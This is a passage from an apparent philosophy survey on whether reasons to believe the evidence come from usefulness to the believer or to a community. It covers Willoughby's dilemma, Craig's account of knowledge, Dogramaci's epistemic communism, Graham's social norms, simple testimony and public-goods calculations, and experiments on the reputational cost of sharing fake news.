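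Leite also suggested that accepting norms on which believing on good evidence is praiseworthy serves people's goals overall, even when a particular belief does them no good. The instrumentalist can then admit that believing the spoiler does nothing for Max today, but say he has a reason to believe it because being someone who follows the evidence helps him do well in life. Leite is not an instrumentalist, but Kornblith and others have held views of this kind.

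Hannon and Woodard compare this to following a map that you reasonably believe will lead you astray, just because the map is usually reliable. The complaint goes back to J. J. C. Smart, who in 1956 accused some utilitarians of rule worship. They said that we should follow certain rules because doing so generally has the best consequences, but also that we should follow them even when it doesn't. Smart thought that someone who cares about consequences has no reason to do this. Alexei could say the same about evidence. If the policy's only merit is that it gets him what he wants, he seems to have no reason to stick to it when he can see that doing so will end his marriage.

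Willoughby gives the charge the form of a dilemma:

1. On a given occasion, either the believer has instrumental reasons to follow the rule or the believer doesn't.
2. If the believer does, somebody who ignored rules and considered only this occasion would have the same reasons to follow the evidence. The rule adds nothing.
3. If the believer doesn't, any reason that remains for following the rule is not instrumental.
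4. So the appeal to rules is either an unnecessary addition to instrumentalism or a departure from it.

Rule consequentialists face a similar dilemma in ethics. Brad Hooker answers it by arguing that in choosing rules we should consider how hard they are to learn, follow and enforce. "Maximise the good" is a poor rule because people can seldom tell what would maximise it. A rule about helping an eighty-three-year-old woman named Mabel across the street is easier to apply but almost never comes up. The best rules are therefore familiar ones, such as "don't lie". The right act is the one that conforms to these rules, even on an occasion when a lie would do more good. So rule consequentialism is consistent, and it differs in practice from the view that we should always do whatever has the best results.

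Willoughby thinks that no instrumentalist should copy this answer. Applied to belief, it makes a belief right because it conforms to the norms, whether or not there is any instrumental reason to conform, and Willoughby regards that as giving up instrumentalism. An instrumentalist who replied that the norms still get their authority from their general usefulness would have to explain why this authority extends to occasions when the norms aren't useful. Worsnip adds that a moralist can offer a moral reason to obey a good rule even when breaking it would be harmless, since many people accept that you shouldn't act in ways that would be disastrous if everybody did the same. An individual instrumentalist, whose rule exists only to serve their own goals, has no comparable reason.

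The instrumentalist can also accept step 2 and say that talk of rules just draws attention to a benefit that is easy to miss. Each time you follow the evidence you strengthen a good habit, and each lapse makes another more likely. Willoughby calls this a promising way to understand the view. It also gives Alexei a reason to worry, since talking himself out of one suspicion may make the next easier to dismiss.

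Willoughby changes Max's story to show that the benefit can still disappear. Max now has good evidence that he is about to die. His working day ends in a minute, he lives next door, and all he wants is to watch his programme without knowing how it ends. Then the colleague shouts the spoiler. Following the evidence may strengthen Max's habit of following it, but he has almost no time left in which the habit could matter. There is a tiny chance that it will, but there is also a tiny chance that blowing a raspberry now will prepare him for some later occasion that calls for one, and nobody thinks that this gives him a reason to blow a raspberry. The habit therefore gives Max only another cheap reason, and the argument against cheap reasons applies to it.

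McGrath's objection applies even when nobody is dying. Suppose you have a good reason to follow a policy of wearing a seat belt whenever you are in a moving car, and you are about to move your car a few yards from the driveway to a quiet street. The policy seems to give you only a very weak reason to put on the belt, which mild discomfort could outweigh. If a reason to follow the evidence came from a policy in the same way, it should be equally weak. But when your evidence rules something out, you have a very strong, perhaps conclusive, reason not to believe it.

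The reasons also seem to differ in character. McGrath imagines thinking that the cat is outdoors, hearing his wife remark how cute it looks asleep on the bookshelf, and turning round to see it there. If asked why he had changed his mind, he would mention the remark and the sight of the cat, and it would be peculiar to talk about the benefits of generally having accurate beliefs. Someone asked why they wear a seat belt on the driveway, however, would mention the policy. This doesn't prove that a policy plays no part in the cat case, since people can act on reasons without knowing what gives those reasons their force, but the difference in strength is harder to explain away.

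### Goals that a person ought to have

According to Müller and Díaz, Cowie and Steglich-Petersen also reply that the goals that count are the ones a person ought to have. In Steglich-Petersen's example, someone about to spray a chemical lawn-repair kit may not care whether it harms the environment, but has strong reason to find out. If there is evidence that it does, they have a reason to believe so, even if they don't want to know.

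The reply obviously helps with careless people. It is less clear how it helps with Kelly's example, because it is hard to say why anyone ought to want to know whether Russell was left-handed. Steglich-Petersen raises this difficulty himself, asking what value or moral requirement a true belief about the number of dust specks on a desk would serve, and whether it isn't a pity to learn the end of a thriller too soon. His solution relies on his claim that evidence by itself only permits belief.

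He supports this claim with two principles about ordinary means and ends. The first, a demand for coherence, is that if you have an aim and think a certain step is necessary to it, you ought either to take the step or to give up the aim. So if you believe something with the aim of getting it right, you ought either to base the belief on adequate evidence or to drop the aim. The principle doesn't require you to form any belief in the first place, which is why evidence permits a belief without requiring it.

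According to the second principle, if you have reason to pursue an aim, you also have a reason to do anything that makes you more likely to achieve it. The strength of this reason depends on how much reason you had to pursue the aim and on how likely you are to succeed. Since you have strong reason to learn whether the lawn kit is harmful, evidence that it is harmful gives you a strong reason to believe so, but equally good evidence about the dust specks gives you no reason to form a belief about them.

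Steglich-Petersen argues that non-instrumentalists can't easily explain this contrast. They might say that evidence always gives us a reason to believe, but one so weak in trivial cases that other concerns outweigh it. But the evidence about the dust may be as good as the evidence about the lawn, so something other than evidence would have to make the difference, and many non-instrumentalists hold that nothing else bears on what to believe. They can reply with Worsnip's distinction between reasons to investigate a question and reasons to believe an answer. We have more reason to investigate the lawn because it matters more, but someone who has already seen conclusive evidence about both may have equally strong reasons to believe each answer.

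The coherence principle also allows a belief without evidence if the believer isn't aiming at truth. The person who believes a particular number for the blades of grass in Central Park might be an example. Steglich-Petersen replies that this would be a rather insignificant wrong, one we all commit much of the time. He thinks it is still wrong because natural selection favoured the mechanisms that regulate our beliefs for their tendency to produce true ones, so even an idle belief fails by the standard of their function.

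Willoughby argues against giving this kind of standard much weight. Part of a hand's function is presumably to manipulate objects with its fingers. But if you had to fall asleep to stay alive, and fiddling with objects would keep you awake, nobody would think you had a reason to fiddle with them just because that is what hands are for. Steglich-Petersen can accept this, because he wants evolution to explain only a trivial fault. But Alexei no longer aims at the truth about Anna, and his fault still doesn't seem trivial.

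Steglich-Petersen could say that Alexei has a reason to want the truth, and so a reason to follow the evidence. But Alexei also seems to have a reason to go on believing that Anna is faithful whether or not she is, and by the same principle this gives him a reason to ignore the evidence. Steglich-Petersen accepts that conclusion for anyone who has a genuine reason to believe something regardless of its truth, and replies that non-instrumentalists must deal with such reasons too. They can do so by calling these reasons practical and the reasons that evidence provides epistemic. It is hard to draw that distinction in a theory that derives both kinds of reason from a person's aims, as in the example of the threatened job.

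The second principle also makes the strength of a reason to believe depend on how important the question is. If two people have the same evidence, the one with more reason to care about the answer has the stronger reason to believe it, whereas Kelly thinks their reasons are the same. McGrath describes the reverse problem, that weak evidence about an important matter could give someone as strong a reason to believe as excellent evidence about a minor one. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper have responded to this problem.

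Müller and Díaz's surveys at first sight seem to support the appeal to goals that a person ought to have. Of the replies they tested, only this one predicted whether participants thought the character ought to believe, after controlling for the others. The correlation was 0.55 in the first survey and 0.39 in the second, where the three statements tested together accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

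But in the second survey, the statement representing this reply was that the character "should develop a preference for believing in line with the available information". A non-instrumentalist could agree with that, and some correlation is unsurprising because the statement is so close to saying that she ought to believe the information. The verdict in the first survey is also awkward for Steglich-Petersen. Participants gave an average of 6.2 out of 7 to the statement that the character had reasons to believe a fact as trivial as Delaware's official drink, but on his view she has none unless there is some practical reason for her to care about it.

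### How much of the puzzle remains

Willoughby suspects that no other source of benefits will do better. Whether something is useful depends on circumstances, so describing one more way in which evidence can be useful still leaves circumstances in which it isn't. The same is true of rules and tools generally. The rules of Twister don't help with planning a funeral, and a knife doesn't help with leading a relaxing meditation. Epistemic norms would have to be a remarkable exception to be useful in every case. Universal instrumentalists need reasons that people could not possibly lack, that come from usefulness, and that are rare enough to explain why we treat evidence differently from everything else that might do us some good.

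Our judgements about cases like Max's are nearly the only evidence that such reasons exist. Willoughby points out that this puts universal instrumentalists in a worse position than Kelly, because they have more to lose if we doubt judgements about strange cases. Kelly uses the judgements to argue that epistemic reasons don't come from usefulness, which isn't so unlikely to begin with. Universal instrumentalists use them to argue that following the evidence is useful in every possible case, which is very unlikely.

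The replies do much better at explaining why following the evidence is usually in a person's interest than at finding a benefit in every case. Kornblith's toaster example shows why somebody with no interest in truth still needs accurate beliefs, and the point about habits explains why a lapse that looks harmless may not be. These benefits help explain why somebody might want to be a person who follows the evidence. But we don't check that one of them outweighs Alexei's marriage before we criticise him, and we wouldn't withdraw the criticism if he showed us that none did. Willoughby and Sharadin, both instrumentalists, accept that the benefit is sometimes missing and look for other explanations of why the norm still seems to hold.

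## How shared rules of belief make testimony reliable

Other people may rely on what Alexei believes about Anna. Her sister may ask him whether the marriage is in trouble, and a friend considering a business with Anna may ask whether she tends to deceive people. If he has talked himself into believing that she is faithful, he will sincerely reassure them both, and they may be worse off for asking. Hannon and Woodard look for the usefulness of epistemic norms among people who depend on testimony, that is, who form beliefs from what others tell them.

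The first half of their argument explains why a community would want its members to share rules about what to believe. It runs as follows:

1. People need true beliefs to get what they want, at least in the long run.
2. Nobody can find out alone everything that they need to know.
3. So people rely on what others tell them, and this puts their welfare in the hands of speakers whose beliefs they usually can't check.
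4. Believing carelessly is often tempting, and people who do it spoil the common stock of information.
5. The remedy is for everyone to follow the same rules of belief, rules that generally lead to the truth, and to press others to follow them.

The second half, about why the rules then seem to bind Alexei, depends on how communities enforce rules and teach them to children. As Gélineau, a critic, formulates the resulting view, you epistemically ought to believe something if and only if you belong to a community whose members enforce certain standards to make testimony reliable, and those standards call for the belief. On this view, you can be obliged to believe something even if nobody will ever ask you about it.

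The first three steps are hard to deny. Universal instrumentalists had to claim that every true belief helps the believer, but step 1 requires only that people generally do badly without true beliefs. For step 4, Hannon and Woodard borrow the English philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between external and internal sources of error. The external source is that the truth may be complicated or hard to find, so that people settle for too little evidence, and the internal source is that people may let their wishes decide what they believe, as Alexei does. Step 5 needs the most support, because there are other ways of coping with careless speakers.

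### How much carelessness a community can stand

A small calculation shows what careless speakers cost everybody else. Suppose you want to know whether a mountain road is open. You have no idea, so you start at even odds, and you will set out only if you are at least 80 per cent confident that it is. Careful speakers get such questions right 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 60 per cent of the time, but you can't tell which kind you are talking to. If *s* is the share of speakers who are careless, and someone tells you that the road is open, your confidence should be

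0.9 × (1 − *s*) + 0.6 × *s* = 0.9 − 0.3*s*.

If no speakers are careless, you can be 90 per cent confident in what you're told, and if all of them are, 60 per cent. Your confidence is exactly 80 per cent, the minimum you need to act, when a third of the speakers are careless. If more than a third are, you can't act on what anybody tells you.

If 40 per cent of speakers are careless, for example, your confidence in an answer is only 78 per cent. Most of the people you might ask would be right nine times out of ten, but you can't tell which ones they are, so you can't rely on their answers. The careful speakers also lose, because nobody can act on their word. In this respect, Hannon and Woodard are right to say that careless believers "pollute the epistemic commons".

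The one-third limit depends on the stakes. Someone who needed to be only 70 per cent confident could rely on a report even if two in three speakers were careless, while someone who needed 90 per cent could do so only if none were. The limit also assumes that you can ask only one person. If half the speakers are careless, one report makes you 75 per cent confident, but two matching reports from people who found out independently make you 90 per cent confident. With two such reports, you could act as long as no more than seven speakers in nine were careless. But independent reports are hardest to get where people are careless, because careless people repeat what they have heard, and two neighbours passing on the same rumour give you little more evidence than one.

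Apart from asking more people, a community can make its members more careful, as Hannon and Woodard propose, or help hearers recognise the speakers who are already careful.

### Picking out good informants

Edward Craig (1990) thought that the second of these needs explains why people have a concept of knowledge. He asked what the concept does for the people who use it, rather than trying to define knowledge. Political philosophers have imagined life without a state to work out what a state is for, and Craig borrowed their method by imagining a community without the concept of knowledge.

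*The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna 2018) describes Craig's state of nature as a small, cooperative group of people who talk face to face, differ in their skills and depend on one another for information. Somebody on the ground wants to know whether a tiger is approaching the village, and somebody at the top of a tree can see. The people on the ground need a way to mark good informants. A typical good informant is likely enough to be right for the purpose at hand, honest, able to convince the person who is asking, within reach and understandable. Others must also be able to recognise a good informant by some sign, such as being up a tree. Craig did not offer these features as a definition, because the mark is still useful when one of them is missing.

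At this stage the mark depends on who is asking and why. Craig argued that it changes when people start to recommend informants to one another. If I recommend someone to you, that person has to be good enough for your purposes as well as mine. If I recommend someone to many people whose purposes I don't know, that person has to satisfy even a very demanding inquirer, who won't accept a lucky guess. This process ends in the concept of knowledge. Craig didn't mean this as history, but he thought it could tell us something about our present concept because situations of both kinds still arise every day.

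The story suggests why people leave a believer's own interests out when they judge a belief. Kelly's biographer and traveller have read the same page about Russell, though only one of them was interested in it. A third person who might rely on either of them has no reason to care about that difference. Similarly, Alexei's marriage doesn't matter to Anna's prospective business partner, who wants to know only whether Alexei is likely to be right.

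The concept of knowledge may mark good informants, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to become one. A shopper can sort bruised apples from sound ones without criticising the apples. Other philosophers doubt that marking informants is the concept's main use, and some think its purpose is to signal that an inquiry can stop, or to give assurance. Mikkel Gerken gives the example of a friend who remarks that Galileo knew in 1616 that the earth orbits the sun. The friend isn't recommending Galileo as a source, since both people already know that it does. Kusch and McKenna reply that a concept can have several functions. That reply is enough for social instrumentalists, who can allow that people do many other things with epistemic words.

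### Why people call beliefs irrational

Criticism can change people as well as sort them. In *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, Dogramaci (2012) asks what we would lose if words such as "irrational" disappeared, and assumes that we use them because they help us get true beliefs. This makes some of our criticism puzzling. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who doesn't know that he is one. Norman's beliefs come out true, but many people want to call them irrational. We don't want to say this about the mathematician John Nash as the film *A Beautiful Mind* portrays him, even though he sees codes and spies that don't exist.

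Dogramaci's solution starts from the idea that epistemic criticism targets the way a person forms beliefs, which he calls their rule. Suppose Smith believes that Barack Obama is a Muslim, and you call this irrational. If she replaces that belief with the belief that Obama is the Antichrist, she hasn't responded to your criticism, because you were objecting to her rule. People mostly condemn rules they don't follow themselves, and most people dislike disapproval enough to adjust. Mutual criticism therefore moves the community towards a shared set of rules.

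According to Dogramaci, argument alone couldn't achieve this. You can persuade somebody to stop trusting a bad newspaper by pointing out its mistakes, because the person already has ways of learning from mistakes. It is harder to change the rules people use to learn from anything, such as how much evidence they require before drawing a conclusion. Someone who believes in a conspiracy because of a few odd facts, or who rejects global warming despite overwhelming data, will treat any new evidence in the same hasty or stubborn way. Dogramaci thinks that changing such a basic rule takes a more "brutish" force than evidence, namely approval and disapproval. This is why we need the word "irrational" as well as the milder "unreliable".

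People who share rules of belief can serve as what Dogramaci calls "epistemic surrogates" for one another. If you use my rules, you will draw the same conclusion from your evidence that I would have drawn. You can then tell me the conclusion without the evidence, and I benefit from observations and calculations I never made. People who reason quickly or think of good explanations can do more of this work for others. Dogramaci calls this view epistemic communism. In later work, Dogramaci and Horowitz also start from the idea that other people's rationality is valuable to you, as your own is.

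Even among people who follow identical rules of belief, conclusions passed on without their evidence can mislead. In Dogramaci's example, a party is choosing its candidate for president. Early polls support the belief that the party will nominate a woman, and later polls support the belief that it will nominate a Black candidate. Someone who heard only these two conclusions might expect the nominee to be a Black woman, but the early polls favoured Hillary Clinton and the later ones favoured Obama. So people sometimes need to pass on their reasons too.

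The account explains well why we respond differently to Norman and Nash. Before anyone could rationally rely on Norman's visions, someone would have to check them by other means. A community that checked every speaker this way would get very little done, and it is more efficient for everyone to be seen using the same methods. So we criticise Norman's way of forming beliefs, and we tell him that his visions are reliable so that he can treat them as evidence. Nash follows the same rules as we do but needs better evidence.

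The account does less to explain why we share the particular rules we do. Dogramaci accepts that a very different set would serve equally well if it were as reliable and everyone used it. Its users might infer Fermat's Last Theorem from an elementary axiom in a single step, and our preference for our own rules would then be a convention. Hannon and Woodard similarly treat epistemic norms as tools, and think it is a mistake to ask whether they are the true ones. But this convention is less free than the choice of which side of the road to drive on, because sharing a rule helps only if the rule is reliable. If everyone formed beliefs by consulting horoscopes, they would share a rule, but their testimony would still be unreliable.

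### From honest speech to careful belief

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams argued that reliable testimony requires two virtues. Accuracy is the desire to find out the truth even when it is difficult, and sincerity is the disposition to say what you mean and resist the temptation to deceive. He added that neither works if people value it only for its usefulness. Hannon and Woodard use this idea to explain why the norms feel binding.

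Rules about evidence promote accuracy, but Graham's *Epistemic Normativity and Social Norms* derives them from sincerity. A social norm, in the sense Graham takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is something that people in a group generally do, generally think they ought to do, and do partly because others approve of it. Eating breakfast isn't a social norm, because people would do it without others' approval. Regular exercise isn't one either, because people recommend it more than they practise it. Telling the truth seems to be one. If a stranger asks you the way to the bookshop, you point in the right direction without working out what you will get in return.

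If you ought to give people true information when they need it, you must have some to give. Graham concludes that you ought to believe on adequate evidence, and that when the evidence falls short you ought to look for more or withhold belief. Graham compares this to sharing food, where people who ought to share good food with the hungry also need to hunt, gather and store it well.

Graham adds, following the philosopher Stephen Grimm, that you can't know in advance what somebody will need to ask you. Kelly has no interest in Russell's left hand, but a biographer might ask him about it tomorrow. The norm therefore covers dull subjects as well as important ones. This explains the norm's breadth better than it explains Kelly's judgement that his reasons are as strong as the biographer's, because nobody is likely to ask him.

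It is less obvious why a community should care what people believe as long as they report the evidence faithfully. Alexei could believe in Anna privately and still tell her business partner about the letters he found. Graham's discussion of memory supplies an answer. People are bad at remembering where their beliefs came from. You may tell a joke to the person who told it to you, or attribute a story to the wrong newspaper, and you often keep a belief long after forgetting the evidence for it. When somebody asks, you can usually do no better than say what you believe, so you need to have been careful when you formed the belief. This explanation is convincing for most beliefs but less so for Alexei's, since he is unlikely to forget the letters, although he may come to remember them as more innocent than they were.

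Graham claims only that some epistemic norms are social norms, and allows that the same norms may have other foundations. The argument rests on common knowledge and on social science about norms in general. Graham grants that real norms are more specific than "believe on adequate evidence". Physicians, for example, ought to look into new treatments, but philosophers needn't.

Henderson (2020), in *Are Epistemic Norms Fundamentally Social Norms?*, argues that epistemic norms are both social norms by which people regulate one another's beliefs and widely shared ideas about how each person can best get at the truth. Henderson compares these two foundations to the sides of an arch. Henderson and Graham (2017), in *Epistemic Norms and the "Epistemic Game" They Regulate*, describe how they fit together. When people follow epistemic norms for the sake of their own true beliefs and then share what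 they learn, they produce a common store of true beliefs as a public good. On this view, individuals looking after themselves provide much of what the community needs, and social pressure matters most where a person's own interest is not enough to make them follow the norms, as in Alexei's case.

### Whether a hearer needs grounds for trust

Epistemologists disagree about what entitles you to believe a stranger. You often have only the stranger's word to go on, which looks like a weak basis for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this the vulnerability problem and notes that Plato and Locke both ranked testimony below other sources of belief because the hearer doesn't check the report.

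Reductionists hold that you need your own grounds for trusting a speaker, such as experience of how often similar speakers are right. Anti-reductionists hold that you may believe what people tell you unless you have reason to doubt it, much as you may believe your eyes. In *Testimony and inferential justification*, Rudy Hiller repeats Elizabeth Fricker's complaint that trust without supporting beliefs is a recipe "for gullibility". Anti-reductionists can answer that children learn almost everything from other people long before they could collect evidence about anyone's reliability.

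Shared rules give the reductionist a reason to trust strangers that doesn't rest on testimony. I take my own rules to be reliable, as Dogramaci thinks everyone must to avoid a general scepticism. I hear the people around me condemn the same mistakes that I condemn, and I infer that they follow much the same rules. A stranger's conclusion is then probably the one I would have reached. I don't have to take anyone's word for what people condemn, because I hear them condemn it.

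The weak point is the inference from what people condemn to what they do. Dogramaci claims only that the two generally go together, and cites psychological research in which people detected bias in others while missing it in themselves. That finding helps explain why other people's criticism is useful, but it also means that somebody who complains about gullible neighbours may be just as gullible. At best, you can infer from shared criticism roughly how many speakers are careful, but not whether the one in front of you is. That is enough in the mountain road example if you can tell that fewer than a third are careless.

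Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer can be justified without knowing any of this. But in the example, people who simply believed what they heard would be right 90 per cent of the time among careful speakers and 60 per cent among careless ones. Shared rules can therefore explain why a habit of trust serves people well, even if they play no part in justifying a particular hearer's belief. Social instrumentalists don't have to take a side in the dispute. If reductionism is false, their account doesn't require hearers to know that others share their rules.

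Nicholas Tebben and John Waterman raise a different worry, about rules that people acquire through pressure. Graham, Bachman and colleagues (2015), in *Epistemic Evaluations*, illustrate it with Abigail, whose disapproval makes Barney adopt her basic rules. Barney had no reason to switch, so Tebben and Waterman conclude that the new rules give him no reasons for his beliefs, and no reason to trust Abigail when she uses the same rules. Graham and colleagues answer that whether a rule now gives you reasons is a separate question from how you acquired it. Dogramaci could say that Barney trusts his current rules just as he trusted his old ones. This keeps the view consistent, but it also implies that if a less sensible neighbour had influenced Barney first, he would have had the same grounds for trusting worse rules and the people who shared them.

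### Thermometers, track records and liars

People also trust things that follow no rules of belief. A thermometer doesn't weigh evidence, but I believe what it shows. Dogramaci concedes the general point, saying that a hearer needs only a rational belief that the speaker is likely to be right. The argument for shared rules is that they are the easiest way for a whole community to have such beliefs. A thermometer measures only temperature, and its manufacturer can test it against other thermometers. But people ask a neighbour about the road, the school and the people next door, and nobody has tested how reliable the neighbour is on any of these subjects.

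Experts are a harder case because, as Graham and colleagues point out, courts pay expert witnesses for procedures that go beyond the ones everyone shares. A patient who looked at an X-ray wouldn't reach the radiologist's conclusion. Dogramaci could reply that the two share basic rules, and that the patient would read the X-ray the same way after the same training. This seems right, but most patients trust radiologists because they rely on qualifications and on hospitals that dismiss people who make too many mistakes, which are ways of keeping track of performance.

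Even a short track record can make a speaker's word reliable enough to act on. Suppose that half the speakers in the mountain-road example are careless, so that a single report leaves you 75 per cent confident. If you check two of a speaker's earlier answers and both were right, your confidence in the next answer rises to 81 per cent, which is enough to act on. A speaker who has made one mistake needs six correct answers to reach the same level. Learning from records needn't involve reasoning about reliability. *The emergent basis of expert trust* describes simulations in which agents come to defer to good performers through simple trial and error.

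But you can learn from a speaker's record only if you can find out whether the answers were right. You will soon discover whether the road was open, but you may never discover whether a witness described a stranger accurately, and each new speaker starts without a record. Dogramaci's point about Norman applies here, since somebody has to learn the truth without the speaker's help before anyone can check the answer. You also can't infer much from a speaker's record on one subject about their reliability on another unless you suppose that they are careful in general. Track records often seem enough for judging whom to trust among people who deal with each other repeatedly on matters they can check. Shared rules work better with strangers, and on questions where the truth comes out late or never.

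Neither remedy makes people honest. Suppose now that every speaker is careful, but that a share *d* of them tell you the opposite of what they believe. The chance that a report is right is then

0.9 × (1 − *d*) + 0.1 × *d* = 0.9 − 0.8*d*,

which falls below 80 per cent once more than one speaker in eight is lying. Liars do more damage than careless speakers because a careless speaker is still right more often than not, while a careful liar misleads you nine times out of ten. A careless liar would mislead you only six times out of ten, so getting liars to follow the evidence makes matters worse.

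Hannon and Woodard mention honesty among the virtues that a community has to teach, and Craig includes it among the marks of a good informant. Dogramaci acknowledges that detecting liars slows the system down, and relies on people mostly trusting one another without checking. Graham's version handles the need for honesty best, because it begins with a norm of telling the truth and treats careful belief as a way of complying with it. So rules of belief help a community only where most people already speak honestly. If more than an eighth of the speakers in the example were liars, nobody could act on a single report, however carefully everyone had followed the evidence.

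## How enforcement and upbringing make the rules feel binding

Alexei benefits when his doctor and neighbours believe carefully, because he relies on what they tell him. He would still benefit if he alone believed whatever suited him. So the benefit to the community doesn't explain why anyone believes carefully when it hurts, or why the rule still seems to bind people who break it. Hannon and Woodard answer that people penalise careless believers and grow up to feel that careless belief is wrong.

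### Coordination problems and public goods

According to Hannon and Woodard, epistemic norms solve "certain coordination problems". In the strict sense, people have a coordination problem when each wants to do whatever the others do. Once most people drive on the left, nobody gains by switching to the right. Drivers need to know which side the others use, but they rarely need to be forced to use it too.

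A public good is something that everyone can use whether or not they helped to produce it, such as a lighthouse. Each shipowner does best if the others pay for the lighthouse, so they may never build one even though they all want it. Here each person is tempted to break the rule while others follow it.

Suppose a community has 100 members. Believing carefully reduces a member's welfare by 2 units, through effort and lost comfort, after subtracting any private advantage of being careful. It also improves the community's shared information, which raises every member's welfare by 0.05 units, including the careful one's. One person's care therefore produces a total benefit of 100 × 0.05 = 5 units. If everyone is careful, each member gains 5 − 2 = 3 units, compared with 0 if nobody is.

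If one member becomes careless while the other 99 stay careful, that member receives 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 and gives up nothing, which is better than 3. The temptation is the same however many others are careful, because a member's own care always takes 2 from them and returns only 0.05. If everybody thinks only of their own gain, they will all be careless and end up with 0.

A penalty can make care the better choice. If the others impose a penalty of 10 on careless members and catch them three times in ten, a careless member loses 3 on average. This reduces the careless member's 4.95 to 1.95, which is less than a careful member gets. Care remains the better choice as long as the chance of being caught is above 19.5 per cent. But if nobody could ever find out, the careless member would keep the whole 4.95, however large the penalty.

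Careful belief partly resembles both a coordination problem and a public-goods problem. Choosing which rules to share is partly a coordination problem, since, as Dogramaci accepts, another set might serve equally well. But Alexei is content with the shared rules and wants only an exception for himself. He would be alarmed to learn that his doctor believed whatever was pleasant. Following the rules is therefore a public-goods problem whenever care burdens a person more than it benefits them. Hannon and Woodard describe this kind of problem when they discuss the temptation to believe carelessly. They also recommend sanctions, which would be largely unnecessary if everyone already wanted to follow the rule.

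### What careless believers lose

People who break social norms may face anything from gossip to violence. Graham describes a thirteenth-century Jewish community in Spain that put a blot on a family's record if it failed to pay its taxes, and barred people with a blot from marrying. Adam Smith thought that disapproval was itself a punishment, because we want others to think well of us. Careless believers rarely face anything as harsh as the Spanish penalty. Hannon and Woodard observe that breaches of epistemic norms seldom arouse the strong feelings that moral breaches do, and suggest that people think moral norms matter more to society's well-being.

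Careless believers mainly lose credibility. In *Epistemic Norms and Epistemic Accountability*, Kauppinen imagines Sam, who makes a confident prediction in the pub about the situation in Ukraine. Sam sincerely believes it but knows no more than anyone else there. Resenting him would be out of place, since nothing important depends on what he says. Instead, his friends will trust him less, which for Kauppinen means giving less credence to what he says, being less willing to investigate things with him, and feeling less confidence in him. They may do this without thinking and show it only by raising an eyebrow.

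Kauppinen denies that reducing our trust in someone is a form of blame. We may resent liars without thinking any worse of their beliefs. Reduced trust is still a kind of sanction, because people who notice they are trusted less tend to be more careful. People dislike having their word discounted, and anyone who wants a reliable partner will look elsewhere.

It can be fair to penalise people for their beliefs even if they can't choose them. Kauppinen gives the example of a driver who had several drinks after a reliable friend said that they were weak. Resenting the driver would be wrong, but the driver should still pay the fine. Likewise, somebody who grew up in a bizarre, isolated community may have terrible habits of belief through no fault of their own, but we should still trust them very little. Penalties can also help, since people can decide to look for more evidence or be warier of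 gossip, even if they can't decide what to believe.

Heil (2025), in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, argues that lowering our trust in someone protects other people. For example, Stephen consults a fortune-teller before buying shares, so his colleague Amari stops trusting his financial advice. Heil compares this to taking away a dangerous driver's licence, which keeps other people safe whether or not the driver is at fault. This opposes Cameron Boult's view that lowering our trust in someone, when it fits a judgement that they are blameworthy, is a typical way of blaming them. Heil also discusses an ageing mother who falls for an email scam. Her child doesn't blame her, because she is senile, but will be less inclined to trust her next investment tip.

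Social instrumentalists can accept either view, because losing trust is unpleasant whatever the motive and may make people more careful. Heil's conditions are more of a problem for them. According to Heil, it is appropriate to lower our trust only if a lapse gives us reason to expect more lapses, and usually only on the same subject. A physicist who reasons badly about face masks may still be a good source on physics. Friends who saw through Alexei would probably discount what he says about Anna and keep asking him about everything else. That is a small loss compared with losing his marriage. In the example, his cost of care would be far more than 2, and a realistic penalty would not be enough to change his mind.

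A community also needs people who will impose the penalties. Criticising somebody takes effort and may make an enemy, while everyone shares the benefit if the person improves, so enforcement is itself a public good. Reduced trust partly avoids this problem because hearers who discount an unreliable speaker are protecting themselves. But letting the speaker know gives the hearers no extra protection, and a sanction can't deter anyone who doesn't notice it. Kauppinen points out that people sometimes show their distrust even when it is against their interest, for example when the person they distrust is influential in their profession. A concern for the norm itself could explain this.

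### Whether falsehoods cost people their reputation

In *Why do so few people share fake news?* (2020), Altay, Hacquin and Mercier tested part of this account in four experiments. In the first, 1,040 Americans read news stories from an invented website or acquaintance. Some read three true stories, some three false ones, and others three of one kind followed by one of the other. They rated, from 1 to 7, how reliable the source was and how likely they would be to pay attention to it again. One false story after three true ones lowered trust by 0.98 points, while one true story after three false ones raised it by only 0.30.

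People were almost as unforgiving when the falsehood favoured their own side. In the second experiment, 1,532 people read political stories. When the stories supported the participant's party, one false story lowered trust in the source by 0.95 points, while one true story raised it by 0.48. The researchers also compared these ratings with Americans' trust in real news outlets. Only sources that had shared no false stories were trusted as much as the mainstream media.

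The other two experiments tested whether people expect this penalty. Altay and colleagues asked 469 social media users how much money they would want for their contacts to see each of twelve false stories. Some imagined sharing the stories from their own account, and others imagined an anonymous account sharing them. On average, 66 per cent of participants wanted at least $10 to share a politically neutral story themselves, and 65 per cent wanted that much to share one that favoured their side. People asked for more when the stories would come from their own account, much as the members of the imaginary community behave better when others can catch them.

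In the fourth experiment, 142 people considered true and false stories about COVID-19. On average, 71 per cent wanted payment to share a false one and 56.5 per cent wanted payment to share a true one. People set a significantly higher price for sharing from their own account than from an anonymous one only when the story was false. So a general reluctance to post seems to be a large part of people's reluctance to post falsehoods, but it isn't all of it. The payments were hypothetical, and Altay and colleagues recommend caution because people may not act as they say they would.

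*Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth* reports evidence that political loyalty does not turn the penalty for spreading falsehoods into a reward. Participants expected other people to think better of them for sharing news that favoured their side, but also for sharing accurate news. Twitter users received more approval for true headlines than for false ones, and the link between accuracy and approval was no weaker when the headlines suited their politics.

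These studies support the claim that people who pass on falsehoods lose credibility and know they will. But the experiments on trust don't separate carelessness from dishonesty, since participants may have thought the source was lying. All the studies also concern what people say in public. Alexei could avoid the penalty by telling nobody what he believes about Anna, and then his case would be like the one in which the chance of being caught is zero.

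### Following a rule because it seems right

A rule that people have internalised works even when nobody is watching. Graham imagines the head of an academic department who wants colleagues to dress formally. The head could pay those who do and assign unpleasant teaching to those who don't. It would be better if the colleagues policed one another, and better still if they came to want to wear ties. People who have internalised a norm follow it "because it's the right thing to do", and may feel ashamed at the thought of breaking it. They also mind when other people break it. Somebody sitting near a queue may get up to confront a person who pushes in, even though the queue-jumping doesn't affect them.

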